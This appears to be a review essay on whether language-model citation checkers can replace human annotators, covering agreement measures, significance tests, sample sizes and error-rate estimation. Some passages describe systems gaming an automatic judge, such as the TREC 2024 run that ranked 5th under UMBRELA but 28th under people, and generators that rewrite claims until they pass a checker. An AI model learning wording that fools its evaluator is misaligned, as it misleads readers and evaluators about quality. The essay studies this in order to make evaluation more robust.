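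In *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), a checker again overestimated the error rate on RAGTruth, flagging 2,584 of 6,921 claims when the human labels marked only 1,206 as unsupported. It caught 86% of the unsupported claims, but 60% of its flags were false alarms. The checker ranked claims fairly well, with an area under the curve of 0.88, so the problem was again largely the threshold. The match between claims and labels was approximate, which may have added some errors. Any checker should overestimate error rates when bad citations are rare and it wrongly rejects even a modest share of good ones.

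Among the hard cases, the direction of error is most predictable for claims that combine distant parts of a source. A checker that reads the source in pieces will tend to wrongly reject these claims, because no piece contains all the evidence. The controlled test used one model, but any checker that splits the source has the same problem. Checkers that read the whole document avoid this particular error, though they may still miss evidence in a long text.

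Checkers tend to accept claims that copy the source but change a detail. All five of Godbole and Jia's checkers did this, and missed details were also a leading cause of error in *AttributionBench* and in the review by Seo and colleagues. The evidence that checkers reject supported paraphrases is weaker, because it comes mainly from the older models in *Verify with Caution*. No comparable test of either pattern covers the decision models that now score highest on LLM-AggreFact.

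A checker's overall leniency depends too much on the task to be a fixed property of the model. GPT-4o was more lenient than the assessors at TREC 2024, but on SciFact it rejected more than half of the claims that people considered supported. The two studies used different prompts and material. A user who had tested GPT-4o in one setting would have expected the wrong kind of mistake in the other.

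## Is agreement between people a sufficient standard for replacing them?

A checker that agrees with people as often as they agree with one another meets a sensible minimum standard, but that alone doesn't justify replacing them with it. Such a checker can still make more mistakes than a person, mostly on hard cases. The standard is also easiest to meet where human labels are worst, and a good result may no longer apply once developers use the checker to choose what a system writes.

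### The case for the standard

A checker should be compared with the person whose work it would do. If two trained annotators agree on 85% of citations, nobody rejects either of them for failing to reach 95%, so requiring 95% agreement from a program would be inconsistent.

Such a demand may also be impossible to meet, since even a perfect checker would disagree with the human labels wherever they are wrong. *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments* (Soboroff, 2024) makes the general point that no system can outperform the answer key used to score it. A second human assessor, scored against the first one's labels, would also fall short of 100%.

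People also make mistakes through inattention. Thakur and colleagues found that assessors at TREC 2024 sometimes overlooked the relevant sentence. A program can misread a passage too, but its error rate doesn't rise over long hours of work.

Human judging also takes a lot of work. Soboroff, who works at NIST, says that judging relevance for a typical TREC track takes six contractors two to four weeks, and they also need training and supervision. The TREC 2024 budget covered only the first citation in each sentence. Without an automatic checker, often nobody checks most citations, so a checker about as good as one person would be a clear gain.

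### An average can hide the hard cases

Suppose 1,000 citations include 900 routine ones and 100 hard ones, and each needs a yes/no verdict.

| | Citations | Two people agree on | Checker and person agree on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 900 | 855 (95%) | 873 (97%) |
| Hard | 100 | 60 (60%) | 42 (42%) |
| All | 1,000 | 915 (91.5%) | 915 (91.5%) |

The totals are identical, but the checker does slightly better than a second person on routine citations and much worse on hard ones.

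The checker also makes more mistakes overall. Assume the two people are equally accurate and everyone's mistakes are independent. If each person is right with probability *a*, they agree with probability *a*² + (1 − *a*)². Agreement of 95% then means each is right on 97.4% of routine citations, and agreement of 60% means each is right on 72% of hard ones. A checker that is right with probability *b* agrees with such a person with probability *ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*). Solving for *b* using the checker's agreement rates with people gives 99.5% on routine citations and 32% on hard ones.

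| | One person's mistakes | The checker's mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Routine | 23 | 4 |
| Hard | 28 | 68 |
| All | 51 | 72 |

With the same agreement, the checker makes about 40% more mistakes than a person. The agreement figure doesn't show this because two raters also agree when both are wrong, as they are in 19 of the 42 agreements on hard citations. A checker that is right only 32% of the time would do better by guessing. A checker could score this low if the hard cases share a feature that misleads it, such as copied wording with one changed detail, a pattern that Godbole and Jia's checkers often missed. In reality, people and checkers probably make some of the same mistakes, so the exact numbers would differ.

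The match between the totals also depends on the mix of citations. If *h* is the share of hard citations, two people agree on 95 − 35*h* percent of all citations, and the checker and a person agree on 97 − 55*h* percent. These rates are equal only when *h* is 0.1.

| Share of hard citations | Two people | Checker and person |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 95.0% | 97.0% |
| 10% | 91.5% | 91.5% |
| 30% | 84.5% | 80.5% |
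| 50% | 77.5% | 69.5% |

A team that tested this checker on simple encyclopedia facts would conclude that it beats a second person, while a team that tested it on complicated medical claims would conclude the opposite.

Defenders of the standard can fairly answer that the average is the right figure when all mistakes are equally serious and the test material resembles the material in use. They can add, also fairly, that people do badly on hard cases, so their verdicts there are weak evidence against the checker. Reporting the hard cases separately would meet much of the objection, and a team could then send those cases to people. But the team would have to recognise them before anyone had judged them. A program can easily pick out long sources, but claims with a subtly altered detail cause mistakes because the alteration is hard to spot.

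### Poor human agreement sets a low bar

The standard is easier to meet when the annotators are less careful. Suppose 80% of citations are supported and each annotator independently gives the right verdict 80% of the time, for supported and unsupported citations alike. Two annotators then agree on 68% of citations (0.8² + 0.2²). A program that calls every citation supported, without reading any, also agrees with each annotator on 68%, because each annotator says "supported" that often.

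| Each annotator is right on | Two annotators agree on | A program that accepts everything agrees with an annotator on | A perfect checker agrees with an annotator on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 68% | 68% | 80% |
| 90% | 82% | 74% | 90% |
| 95% | 90.5% | 77% | 95% |

In the top row, the agreement figures for a useless program and a perfect checker differ by only 12 points. With 100 citations, each figure has a margin of error of 8 or 9 points, so a small study could easily fail to tell the two apart.

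Cohen's kappa does expose the program that accepts everything, because that program scores 0. But the two annotators' kappa is only 0.26, and a checker could match that and still be poor.

The usual defence of a checker is that the task itself causes low agreement among people, and that a checker can't be worse than a human process that was already unreliable. This is a good argument for choosing the checker over those same annotators, but it doesn't show that either is good enough to rely on. Low agreement may also have a cause that the researchers could remove. The students in *SimInter*, for example, had no rule about how much evidence "supported" required. A checker's agreement with those students would be weak evidence of how well it would match people with clear instructions.

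### A checker repeats its mistakes

When many people label a dataset, some of their mistakes cancel out. Soboroff describes a 1998 study in which Ellen Voorhees found that assessors disagreed about which documents were relevant, but their differences didn't change the ranking of the systems in a TREC evaluation.

Several annotators' biases can partly cancel out, but a single checker's bias does not. Suppose ten annotators each label 100 of 1,000 citations. Some are lenient and some are strict, so the share each accepts is typically 10 points too high or too low. If their biases are unrelated, the overall share will typically be off by only 10/√10, or about 3 points. A checker with a 10-point bias will be off by 10 points however many citations it labels. Pairwise agreement doesn't show this difference, because it compares the checker with one annotator at a time, and the checker's bias is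 no larger than each annotator's.

A repeated mistake can also favour one system over another. Soboroff cites work by Alaofi and colleagues on relevance judgments, in which language models' false positives seemed to depend on whether the passage contained words from the query. Such a judge would unfairly favour a search system that matches words. *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment* (Clarke and Dietz, 2024) cites evidence from Balog and colleagues that language models used as judges favour search systems that also use language models. A citation checker might similarly favour answers written by a related model, but these studies of relevance didn't test that.

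People share biases too, as Rashkin and colleagues' annotators did, and averaging their judgments doesn't remove those biases. Other errors cancel only when judgments are averaged, and someone deciding whether to trust one citation usually has only one verdict, whether from a person or a checker. A checker's repeated mistake is easier to fix than people's. A developer who finds that a checker rejects rounded numbers can change the prompt and rerun the whole dataset overnight, while ten annotators would have to start again.

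These replies are convincing for individual verdicts, but less so for a benchmark or a published error rate, where an unnoticed bias affects every result. Adding checkers helps only if they make different mistakes, but language models often make the same ones.

### Some citations have two reasonable verdicts

Taking a majority vote assumes that each item has one correct label and that disagreement is noise around it. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019), in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, tested this assumption on natural language inference, the task that entailment models come from. They took 100 sentence pairs from each of five datasets and asked 50 crowd workers per pair to rate how likely the second sentence was to be true, given the first, on a slider from "definitely not true" to "definitely true". After removing unreliable workers and unusable pairs, they had 496 pairs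 with an average of 39 ratings each.

If disagreement is only noise, the ratings for a pair should form one cluster, which may be wide if the pair is hard. If people read the pair in two ways, the ratings should form two clusters, and new raters should reproduce them. To test this, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski set aside ten ratings per pair and fitted two models to the rest, one with a single cluster and one that allowed several. They then compared how well each model predicted the ten ratings.

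Most pairs had a single cluster of ratings, but in 20% of pairs a second cluster held more than a fifth of the weight. For one such pair, the rating depended on whether swatting something is necessarily forceful. More raters would not settle this, because both groups understand the sentence but disagree about what "swatting" implies.

More context didn't settle such disagreements either. In a separate experiment, the variance of raters' scores was 0.34 when they compared two words, 0.41 for two sentences, and 0.56 for a full paragraph and a sentence. Longer texts take more effort to read, which could explain some of the increase. However, the ratings also split more sharply into separate clusters with sentences and paragraphs than with single words, which random lapses of attention wouldn't cause.

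The 20% figure doesn't apply to citations. These workers judged how likely a sentence was, using brief instructions and their own background knowledge, whereas under citation guidelines annotators usually judge whether the passage itself supports the statement. That stricter rule would turn some cases that divided the workers into clear rejections. Seo and colleagues, using another method, classed 9% of their items as ambiguous.

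Annotators can also split when only one label is correct. *The Extraordinary Failure of Complement Coercion Crowdsourcing* (2020) describes an inference task with sentences like "she began the book", where the reader has to supply the missing action. Usually only one label was correct, but annotators disagreed because they had trouble imagining a different scenario. Accepting both labels there would preserve a mistake, so somebody has to read the divided items before deciding how to treat them.

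*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) examines how items with two reasonable verdicts distort agreement between people and checkers. It distinguishes a *forced choice*, where the rater picks one label, from a *response set*, where the rater marks every label that could reasonably apply.

In an invented example, 100 readers judge a citation. 40 think only "supported" is a reasonable label, 30 think only "unsupported" is, and 30 would accept either. If those 30 split evenly when forced to choose, the result is 55 to 45 for "supported". Suppose a checker, over 100 runs, rates each label, or both, as reasonable exactly as often as the readers do, but always chooses "unsupported" when it rates both as reasonable. It answers "supported" 40 times and "unsupported" 60 times. Its majority verdict is the opposite of the readers', so a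 benchmark would count it as wrong, even though it differs from them only in how it chooses when both labels are reasonable. A different checker that never rates both labels as reasonable, and answers 55 to 45, would match the readers' split perfectly while missing the ambiguity.

Guerdan and colleagues prove that nobody can recover the response sets from forced choices unless the instructions specify what to do in every doubtful case, for example by providing a "maybe" label. They then used various agreement measures to pick the best judge for 11 rating tasks, including entailment and factual consistency, and checked how well the chosen model filtered text and estimated error rates. In the final version of the study, which covers nine language models, they report that the usual forced-choice measures selected judges up to 31% worse than those selected using response sets.

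That is a large effect, but the most striking example concerns toxic comments, and the size of the effect for citation support is unknown. The researchers also assumed a range of values for how often someone who chose one label would have accepted the other, rather than collecting response sets from people. On SNLI, an entailment dataset, they show a case in which Cohen's kappa picked the same model as a direct test of error-rate estimates did.

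When both verdicts on a single citation are reasonable, either answer from the checker is acceptable. But the checker may resolve doubt the same way every time, so which way it does so matters a lot for an error rate. Clearer instructions would help both people and checkers, and Guerdan and colleagues recommend them wherever possible.

### The two kinds of mistake have different costs

Raw agreement counts a missed bad citation and a false alarm equally. Suppose a careful person finds 100 unsupported citations among 1,000. Checker A misses 40 of them and wrongly flags 20 good ones, while Checker B misses 20 and wrongly flags 40. Both agree with the person on 94% of the citations.

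Checkers A and B agree with people equally often, but which one is better depends on the use. A misses 40 bad citations and wrongly flags 20 good ones, while B misses 20 and wrongly flags 40. In a hospital, a missed bad citation might do 20 times as much harm as a needless review, so the total harm would be 40 × 20 + 20 = 820 for A and 20 × 20 + 40 = 440 for B. If a writing tool instead deletes every flagged sentence, and losing a good sentence is twice as bad as keeping a weak citation, the totals are 40 + 20 × 2 = 80 for A and 20 + 40 × 2 = 100 for B.

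Tuning the hospital's checker to agree with people would make it worse for the hospital. Missing an unsupported citation does 20 times as much harm there as a false alarm, so if *p* is the probability that a citation is unsupported, flagging it is worthwhile when 20*p* > 1 − *p*, or *p* > 1/21. The checker should therefore flag any citation with more than about a 5% chance of being unsupported, including many that a person would sensibly label "supported".

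Defenders of the standard can argue that a team should first choose a checker by its agreement with people, then set the threshold to suit the use. Guerdan and colleagues similarly argue that the user should decide how to resolve doubtful items. A content moderator, for instance, may want to remove anything that is toxic under at least one reasonable reading. Setting a threshold works well if the checker returns a usable score. Otherwise the team has to reword the prompt. In either case, the published agreement figure no longer applies to the checker in use.

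### Agreement can fail after selection

Agreement studies mostly use text that was written and selected without using the checker. But a developer with a good checker has good reason to build it into the system that writes the text, by deleting statements that fail, choosing the best-scoring draft, or training the system to pass.

Suppose a system writes 1,000 statements with citations, of which 100 are unsupported. An automatic checker rejects 80 of those 100 and wrongly rejects 45 of the 900 supported ones, so it judges 93.5% of the statements correctly.

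| | Statements kept | Actually unsupported | Unsupported according to the checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 1,000 | 100 (10%) | 125 (12.5%) |
| Delete what fails | 875 | 20 (2.3%) | 0 |
| Rewrite what fails, up to five attempts in all | 967 | 67 (7%) | 0 |

Deleting the citations that fail the check helps readers, because the share of bad citations falls from 10% to 2.3%. The checker's accuracy on the remaining text rises to 97.7%, but it catches none of the remaining bad citations, because they are the ones it missed.

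Rewriting is riskier because repeated attempts give the system more chances to find wording that gets past the checker. If each version of an unsupported statement has a 20% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of five versions passes is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. This calculation assumes that the attempts are independent and that rewriting never fixes the underlying problem. Real rewrites would sometimes fix it, and the checker would reject some bad claims whatever the wording. Training might increase this risk, because the system could learn which wording usually passes.

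The obvious remedy is to have the final text evaluated by people or by another checker that had no part in producing it. A second checker helps only to the extent that it catches errors the system's own checker misses.

### The dispute over relevance assessors

Researchers in information retrieval have debated many of these problems and tested some of them. Their debate is about *relevance*, or whether a passage is useful for a query. A passage can be relevant to a question without supporting the sentence that cites it.

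The case for automation comes partly from TREC 2024, where Upadhyay and colleagues compared NIST assessors with UMBRELA, a tool that uses a language model to grade relevance. Rankings of 75 search systems based on the two sets of judgments were similar, with a Kendall's tau of 0.89. Clarke and Dietz quote their conclusion that UMBRELA's judgments "can replace fully manual judgments to accurately capture run-level effectiveness". Soboroff quotes Thomas and colleagues, who found that a language model's labels for a commercial search engine were "more accurate than any third-party labeler, including staff".

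Clarke and Dietz object that the high tau depends on weak systems that are easy to tell apart. Among the 20 best systems, tau fell to 0.51, which means UMBRELA and the assessors ordered about a quarter of the pairs differently. New research usually has to show an improvement over the best systems, so these comparisons matter most. However, people had judged only 27 queries, so chance may explain some of the reversals.

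One team tried to exploit automatic scoring. It gathered the top 20 passages from each of 15 preliminary searches, had GPT-4o grade them, and then had a language model compare the best ones in pairs. The resulting run ranked 5th when scored by UMBRELA, the automatic judge, but 28th when scored by the human assessors. The team graded the passages with a published prompt that was different from UMBRELA's, so keeping an automatic judge's prompt secret may not prevent this kind of exploitation.

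Sorting results with a model can also bring a real improvement. Another run from the same team reordered the organisers' baseline results by a language model's grades, and its rank rose from 9th to 4th under the assessors' judgments and from 7th to 3rd under UMBRELA's.

Clarke and Dietz then simulated what would happen if every system did this. They reordered all the submitted results by UMBRELA's labels and scored them twice, once with those labels and once with the assessors'. The reordering generally improved the results by the assessors' labels, but it made UMBRELA much less reliable for ranking systems. Tau between the two rankings of the top 60 systems fell from about 0.85 to 0.63. Among the top five it was −0.40, which means the rankings disagreed on the order of seven of the ten pairs. Twelve systems scored above 0.95 out of 1 with UMBRELA's labels, but only 0.68 to 0.72 with the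 assessors'.

This case is extreme because the same labels were used both to select the results and to score them. A developer who ran a separate copy of the tool would get somewhat different labels. But the pattern is the same as in the example of deleted citations, where selection improved the text but left faults that the checker could not find.

Soboroff objects that if a language model writes the answer key, a later and better model will lose points wherever it corrects the key, even if no one exploits the judge. He also warns that a poor key can distort the top of the ranking most. In a 2001 experiment, he and two colleagues replaced the assessors' judgments with a random selection of the documents that systems had retrieved, and the best systems looked like the worst. Other researchers later explained this result by noting that, in one TREC collection, an average of 11 systems had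 found each relevant document, compared with 3 for each irrelevant one. Random selection therefore favoured popular documents, while the best systems stood out by finding documents that others missed.

He does allow some uses of language models. A model could write the key if it had information that the tested systems lacked, such as human judgments on the same topics. It could also help catch assessors' mistakes, though people tend to trust a computer's suggestions too readily. An earlier paper, *Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment* (2023), discusses ways to divide the work between people and models. According to Clarke and Dietz, it found a tau of 0.86 with GPT-3.5 and still argued strongly against abandoning human assessment.

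Some of these arguments are weaker for citation support. Clarke and Dietz hold that only people can provide a gold standard for relevance, because search systems exist to serve human needs. Whether a passage supports a claim depends more on what the passage says, so anyone can challenge a person's verdict by pointing to a line in the text.

The argument about selection applies at least as strongly to support. A support checker needs only the sentence and the cited passage, and the system that wrote the sentence has both, so the developer can run the same checker on every sentence before publishing it.

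Soboroff's point about answer keys also applies to the RAGTIME labels that GPT-5 Mini supplied, because a better checker would lose points each time it correctly disagreed with one of them.

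## How can one test whether a checker may replace a person?

A fair test compares the checker with a person on the same citations and scores both against the verdicts of several other people. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) turns this comparison into a statistical test that often needs only 50 to 100 labelled items. But a checker can pass this test and still miss half of the unsupported citations. Measuring how many it misses takes a much larger sample, about 1,400 citations if one in ten is unsupported.

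A team could validate a checker in this order:

1. Decide what the checker is for and how costly each kind of mistake would be.
2. Draw a random sample of the citations it will have to judge.
3. Have at least three people label each citation independently.
4. Add extra hard cases, and weight the results to correct for them.
5. Compare the checker with each person in turn, using the other people's verdicts as the reference.
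6. Report results separately for supported and unsupported citations, and for each type of hard case.

### Choosing the use and the sample

The first step is to decide how the checker will be used, because that determines how good it has to be. Medical researchers plan studies of diagnostic tests in a similar way. *Targeted test evaluation*, a framework for such studies, distinguishes a test that replaces an existing one from a *triage* test, which selects the patients who will get the existing test. A citation checker could likewise replace human readers or select which citations they check.

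For some uses, a weak checker is enough. *Averaging Bias* (2026), a study of faithfulness labels for summaries, calculated how often a checker could be wrong about individual sentences before the study's analysis would fail. On one benchmark the limit was 32%, and Llama 3.1 8B disagreed with the human annotator on 29% of sentences. It was therefore good enough for that analysis, although it is too unreliable to trust on a single citation.

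The sample should come from the system and subjects the checker will be used on. Drawing it at random, rather than by the checker's verdicts, keeps the natural share of unsupported citations and gives the checker's misses a fair chance of appearing. For this reason, *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) sampled at random from a set of answers, only 29% of which were correct.

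The people labelling the sample shouldn't see the checker's verdict, because Thakur and colleagues found that assessors who see a label tend to keep it. The team should also save each person's verdict before any discussion. The comparison needs a third person's verdict on every citation, not only on those where the other two disagree.

A random sample may contain few hard cases, so the team can add more if it tracks how common they are. Suppose 1,000 of a system's 10,000 citations are hard because they combine facts from distant parts of a source. The team labels 300 of these and 300 of the other 9,000, and finds that the checker agrees with people on 70% of the hard citations and 95% of the rest. The simple average, 82.5%, is too low because half of the sample is hard but only a tenth of all citations are. Weighting each group by its real share gives 0.1 × 70 + 0.9 × 95 = 92.5%. The team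 should report both this overall figure and the 70% for hard citations.

This works only for hard cases that the team can recognise in advance. Errors that the team plants have no natural share in the system's output, so the team can't weight them this way and needs a separate figure for them.

### The alternative annotator test

Suppose Ann and two other people have labelled 100 citations, and the checker has judged the same ones. The test by Calderon and colleagues works as follows:

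1. Leave Ann out.
2. For each citation, score Ann's label by the share of the remaining people who chose the same one. Score the checker's label in the same way.
3. Calculate *C*, the share of citations on which the checker scored at least as well as Ann, and *P*, the share on which Ann scored at least as well as the checker. Ties count towards both.
4. Test whether *C* is greater than *P* − ε, where ε is an allowance for the checker's lower cost.
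5. Repeat this with each of the other two people left out.
6. The checker passes if it wins at least half of these comparisons.

The null hypothesis is that *C* ≤ *P* − ε, meaning that the checker is worse than the person by at least ε. The checker wins if a paired t-test rejects this hypothesis. Suppose Ann is closer to the others on 12 citations, the checker is closer on 7, and they tie on 81. Then *P* is 0.93 and *C* is 0.88. With ε = 0.2, the p-value is about 0.0004 and the checker wins, but with ε = 0.1, the p-value is 0.13 and it does not.

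Running several tests makes it more likely that the checker wins one by luck, so Calderon and colleagues apply the Benjamini–Yekutieli correction, which makes each win harder. With three people, the checker must win against at least two.

Calderon and colleagues suggest an ε of 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators such as trained students, and 0.1 for crowd workers. The value is highest for experts because replacing them saves the most money. But teams tend to hire experts where mistakes are serious, so the default is most lenient where it should perhaps be strictest. They accept any value that a researcher can justify, including by how serious mistakes would be. In their experiments, nearly every model passed when ε was above 0.3 and nearly every model failed when it was below 0.05, so a team should fix ε before seeing the results.

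They tried six models from 2024 on ten datasets, from restaurant reviews to images of skin lesions. On nine of the ten, at least one model passed with at least one prompt. None of the datasets concerns citations, but one part of SummEval, a collection of rated summaries, covers a similar task. Experts rated how consistent each summary was with its source on a scale from 1 to 5.

### What a pass can hide

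Most of those consistency ratings were 5, which exposed a weakness in the test. Mistral-7B also gave mostly 5s, so it tied with the experts on most items and passed on consistency, although its scores for SummEval as a whole barely correlated with theirs (0.12). Calderon and colleagues acknowledge that a model that always answered 5 would pass.

Citation checking has the same problem when most citations are supported. In an invented sample, three people agree that 90 of 100 citations are supported and 10 are not.

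| Checker | Each person's lead (*P* − *C*) | Passes with ε = 0.2 | ε = 0.15 | ε = 0.1 | Lead after reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 0.10 | Yes | No | No | 0.50 |
| Catches 5 of the 10 unsupported citations, with no false alarms | 0.05 | Yes | Yes | Yes | 0.25 |

A checker that never flags anything passes with the allowance for experts, and one that misses half of the bad citations passes even with the strictest allowance.

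One can correct for this by weighting each citation by the inverse of its label's frequency, as Calderon and colleagues describe in an appendix. Each unsupported citation here then counts nine times as much as a supported one, so both labels have equal influence, and neither checker passes. The weighted result is less precise, because the 100 citations now provide about as much information as 36 equally weighted ones.

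Reweighting doesn't help with citations that people disagree about. With three people and yes/no verdicts, the checker can't lose on a citation that splits them two to one. If the team leaves out someone from the majority, the remaining two disagree, so any answer scores one half and the checker ties. If it leaves out the dissenter, that person scores zero, so the checker ties or wins. The checker can therefore lose only on unanimous citations, however bad its verdicts on disputed ones are. One could defend this because a split vote is weak evidence of the right answer, but hard cases then need a separate check, ideally with more people or an expert who can point to the decisive line.

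A pooled result can also combine good and bad performance. On the skin lesions, all the models that could read images passed for colour but performed poorly on shape. Calderon and colleagues recommend testing each domain separately, correcting for the total number of comparisons and reporting how many domains the model passed. A team checking citations could treat numerical claims, paraphrases and claims that combine several passages as separate domains.

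Trying many checkers and reporting the best one makes a pass less meaningful. *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026), a study of essay grading, found that at least one combination of model and prompt passed the test for 90 of 103 grading criteria. It evaluated 5,787 combinations, about 56 per criterion, and 42% passed. If none of 56 checkers were good enough and each had an independent 1% chance of passing by luck, at least one would pass 43% of the time. The study presents its best results as an upper bound. A team should choose a checker on one set of citations and test it on another.

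*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) addresses some of these problems with a newer test that also works when different people label different citations. For each item, the test draws three human labels and replaces one at random with the model's. It then compares Krippendorff's alpha with and without the replacement. By default, the replacement may increase disagreement by up to 10%. If alpha among people is 0.60, their disagreement is 0.40 and may rise to 0.44, so alpha may fall to 0.56. The test repeats this on resampled items, and the model passes if at least about 95% of the repetitions stay within the limit.

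Because alpha corrects for chance, a checker that accepts everything does badly. In the sample of 90 good and 10 bad citations, it would lower alpha from 1 to about 0.47. The test also gave sensible results on a set of images with known labels, where people were right 94% of the time on average. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least that accurate passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did.

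Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets. Models passed in 71 of 201 cases with the default prompt and in 95 with each model's best prompt. The result depended mainly on the task, so passing on one kind of text is weak evidence that a model would pass on another. Omar and colleagues recommend the test only if alpha among people is at least 0.2, because in simulations a model that answered at random began to pass when alpha fell below 0.1.

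Neither test can detect errors that the checker shares with people. In the alternative annotator test, a model that always gave the majority's label would get a perfect score, even when the majority had overlooked a line in the source.

Rare but serious errors are the largest omission. Suppose one citation in 1,000 gives a dangerously wrong drug dose. A sample of 100 citations has a 90% chance of containing no such error, and any it does contain counts no more than a trivial slip. A team that worries about such errors has to collect or plant examples and measure how many the checker catches.

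### How many citations it takes

The catch rate is what medical researchers call the *sensitivity* of a test. *A simple nomogram for sample size for estimating sensitivity and specificity* gives Buderer's formula for the number of cases a study needs. For citations, it becomes

n = 1.96² × *S* × (1 − *S*) / (*L*² × *p*)

To estimate a checker's catch rate with 95% confidence, a team needs 1.96² × *S*(1 − *S*) / *L*² unsupported citations, where *S* is the expected catch rate and *L* is the margin of error on either side. Dividing that number by *p*, the share of citations that are unsupported, gives the number of random citations to check. With an expected catch rate of 90% and a margin of 5 points, the team needs 3.84 × 0.9 × 0.1 / 0.0025, or about 140, unsupported citations. Finding them takes about 1,400 random citations if one in ten is unsupported, and about 2,800 if one in twenty is.

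Published sample sizes for medical tests are similar. *G6PD testing in support of treatment and elimination of malaria* recommends 158 cases and 1,580 samples for the same catch rate, margin and prevalence.

The table shows how uncertain the catch rate is in smaller samples, assuming that one citation in ten is unsupported and the checker catches 90% of the unsupported citations in the sample.

| Random citations | Unsupported | 95% interval for the catch rate |
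|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 60–98% |
| 200 | 20 | 70–97% |
| 400 | 40 | 77–96% |
| 1,400 | 140 | 84–94% |

Most validation samples are small. *Verifiable by Construction* used 70 pairs, Wu and colleagues used 400, and *Averaging Bias* used 492 sentences from 100 summaries. These sizes can be enough to estimate overall agreement, but they usually leave the catch rate very uncertain. Few researchers seem to calculate the size they need. For *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) manually reviewed 284 papers on long machine-written texts and found such calculations "exceedingly rare" in the papers' human evaluations.

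Labelling 1,400 citations three times each requires 4,200 verdicts, which would take about 85 hours at 73 seconds each, the time Rashkin and colleagues' annotators took for a conversational answer. Labelling each citation only once would cut the time by two-thirds, but when unsupported citations are rare, even a few wrong labels can badly distort the catch rate.

Reporting results by type of case requires a still larger sample, because each type needs its own set of unsupported citations. A margin of error of 10 percentage points is more realistic here, since it requires only about 35 unsupported citations per type. Random sampling is impractical for very rare errors. If one citation in 1,000 contains a serious error, finding 140 such errors would require sampling about 140,000 citations.

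### Estimating a system's error rate

Some teams only want to know what share of a system's citations are unsupported. They can use *prediction-powered inference*, a method that Angelopoulos and colleagues published in 2023, to combine many checker verdicts with a few human labels. The checker judges every citation, people label a random sample, and the difference between them in that sample corrects the checker's figure:

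estimated error rate = share the checker flags among all citations + (share people flag in the sample − share the checker flags in the sample)

In an invented example, a system has written 10,000 citations and people have labelled 500 of them. The table compares two possible checkers.

| | More accurate checker | Less accurate checker |
|---|---|---|
| Sample: flagged by people and the checker | 45 | 40 |
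| Sample: flagged only by the checker | 10 | 45 |
| Sample: flagged only by people | 5 | 10 |
| Flagged by the checker among all 10,000 | 12% | 18% |
| Correction | −1 point | −7 points |
| Estimated error rate | 11% ± 1.6 | 11% ± 2.9 |
| Estimate from the 500 human labels alone | 10% ± 2.6 | 10% ± 2.6 |

With the more accurate checker, the 500 labels give as precise an estimate as about 1,300 would without it. The method also corrects the less accurate checker's bias, but that checker disagrees with people so often, and adds so much noise, that the team would get a better estimate from the labels alone. A later version of the method, PPI++, reduces a poor checker's influence on the estimate.

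*Towards a rigorous evaluation of RAG systems* (2025) gives an example of this problem. Its language-model judge overestimated the relevance of answers, by a factor of two on one topic, and sometimes agreed with people little more than chance would predict. Adding the judge's verdicts to the human labels changed the estimates little and left them about as uncertain.

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) uses the same kind of data but estimates the error rate together with the judge's catch rate and false-alarm rate. With either approach, the labelled sample must come at random from the output of the system being evaluated, because checkers overstate some systems' error rates more than others'.

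A checker can support a sound estimate of the average even when its individual verdicts are unreliable. The less accurate checker in the table leads to an estimate of 11%, but 45 of its 85 flags in the sample are false alarms, and it misses 10 of the 50 citations that people flagged. The correction lowers the overall rate by 7 percentage points but doesn't identify which flags are wrong.

### What each use requires

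| Use | What the team has to show | Human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking systems | Differences between systems' corrected error rates are larger than their margins of error | A few hundred random citations per system |
| First-pass screening, with people reviewing what the checker flags | A high enough catch rate, and few enough flags for the reviewers to handle | About 1,400 random citations if one in ten is unsupported |
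| Full replacement | Catch and false-alarm rates close to a person's, including on hard cases | The same number, with at least three labels each, plus extra hard cases and serious errors |

Ranking systems needs the least evidence, but systems with similar error rates are still hard to tell apart. If each system's error rate has a margin of 1.6 points, as with the more accurate checker above, the difference between two systems has a margin of about 2.3 points. The team could tell a system with 10% unsupported citations from one with 15%, but not from one with 12%.

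For screening, the right balance between misses and false alarms depends on how much people can review. Bouttell and Hawkins (2021), in *Evaluation of Triage Tests When Existing Test Capacity Is Constrained*, modelled rapid COVID-19 tests used to decide who should get a laboratory test. When laboratory capacity was limited, triage found more cases if the rapid test gave few false alarms. The same happens in an invented set of 10,000 citations of which 1,000 are unsupported:

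| | Citations flagged | Bad citations found if people review 1,000 | If people review every flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| No checker, random review | – | 100 | – |
| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 20% of good citations | 2,700 | 333 | 900 |
| Catches 80%, wrongly flags 5% of good citations | 1,250 | 640 | 800 |

The checker that catches 90% is better for a team that can review every flag, but a team with few reviewers should prefer the one that catches 80%. A conformal threshold can set the catch rate, but only for citations like those used to calibrate it. Validation should also include the reviewers, because the flags may anchor their judgments.

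Goo and colleagues add a step before human review. When their checker finds that a citation doesn't support its claim, the tool picks the most promising of the other passages the system was given and runs the checker on it. If the checker approves the new passage, the tool moves the citation there. Otherwise, it flags the claim. This may save reviewers a lot of work, but because the same checker approves the replacement, a passage it wrongly approves can become a new bad citation that nobody reviews.

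Full replacement requires the most evidence because no person will correct the checker's mistakes. The team should compare the checker's catch rate with that of a left-out person, again using the remaining people as the reference. If the checker and the person give different verdicts on one in ten unsupported citations, the team needs about 150 such citations to measure the gap between their catch rates to within 5 percentage points. If they differ on one in five, it needs about 300.

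People should also keep labelling a small random sample after the checker replaces them, because its errors can change with a new prompt, an updated model or a different system writing the text. If they find no unsupported citations in a random sample of 300 that the checker accepted, they can be 95% confident that less than about 1% of all the citations it accepts are unsupported.
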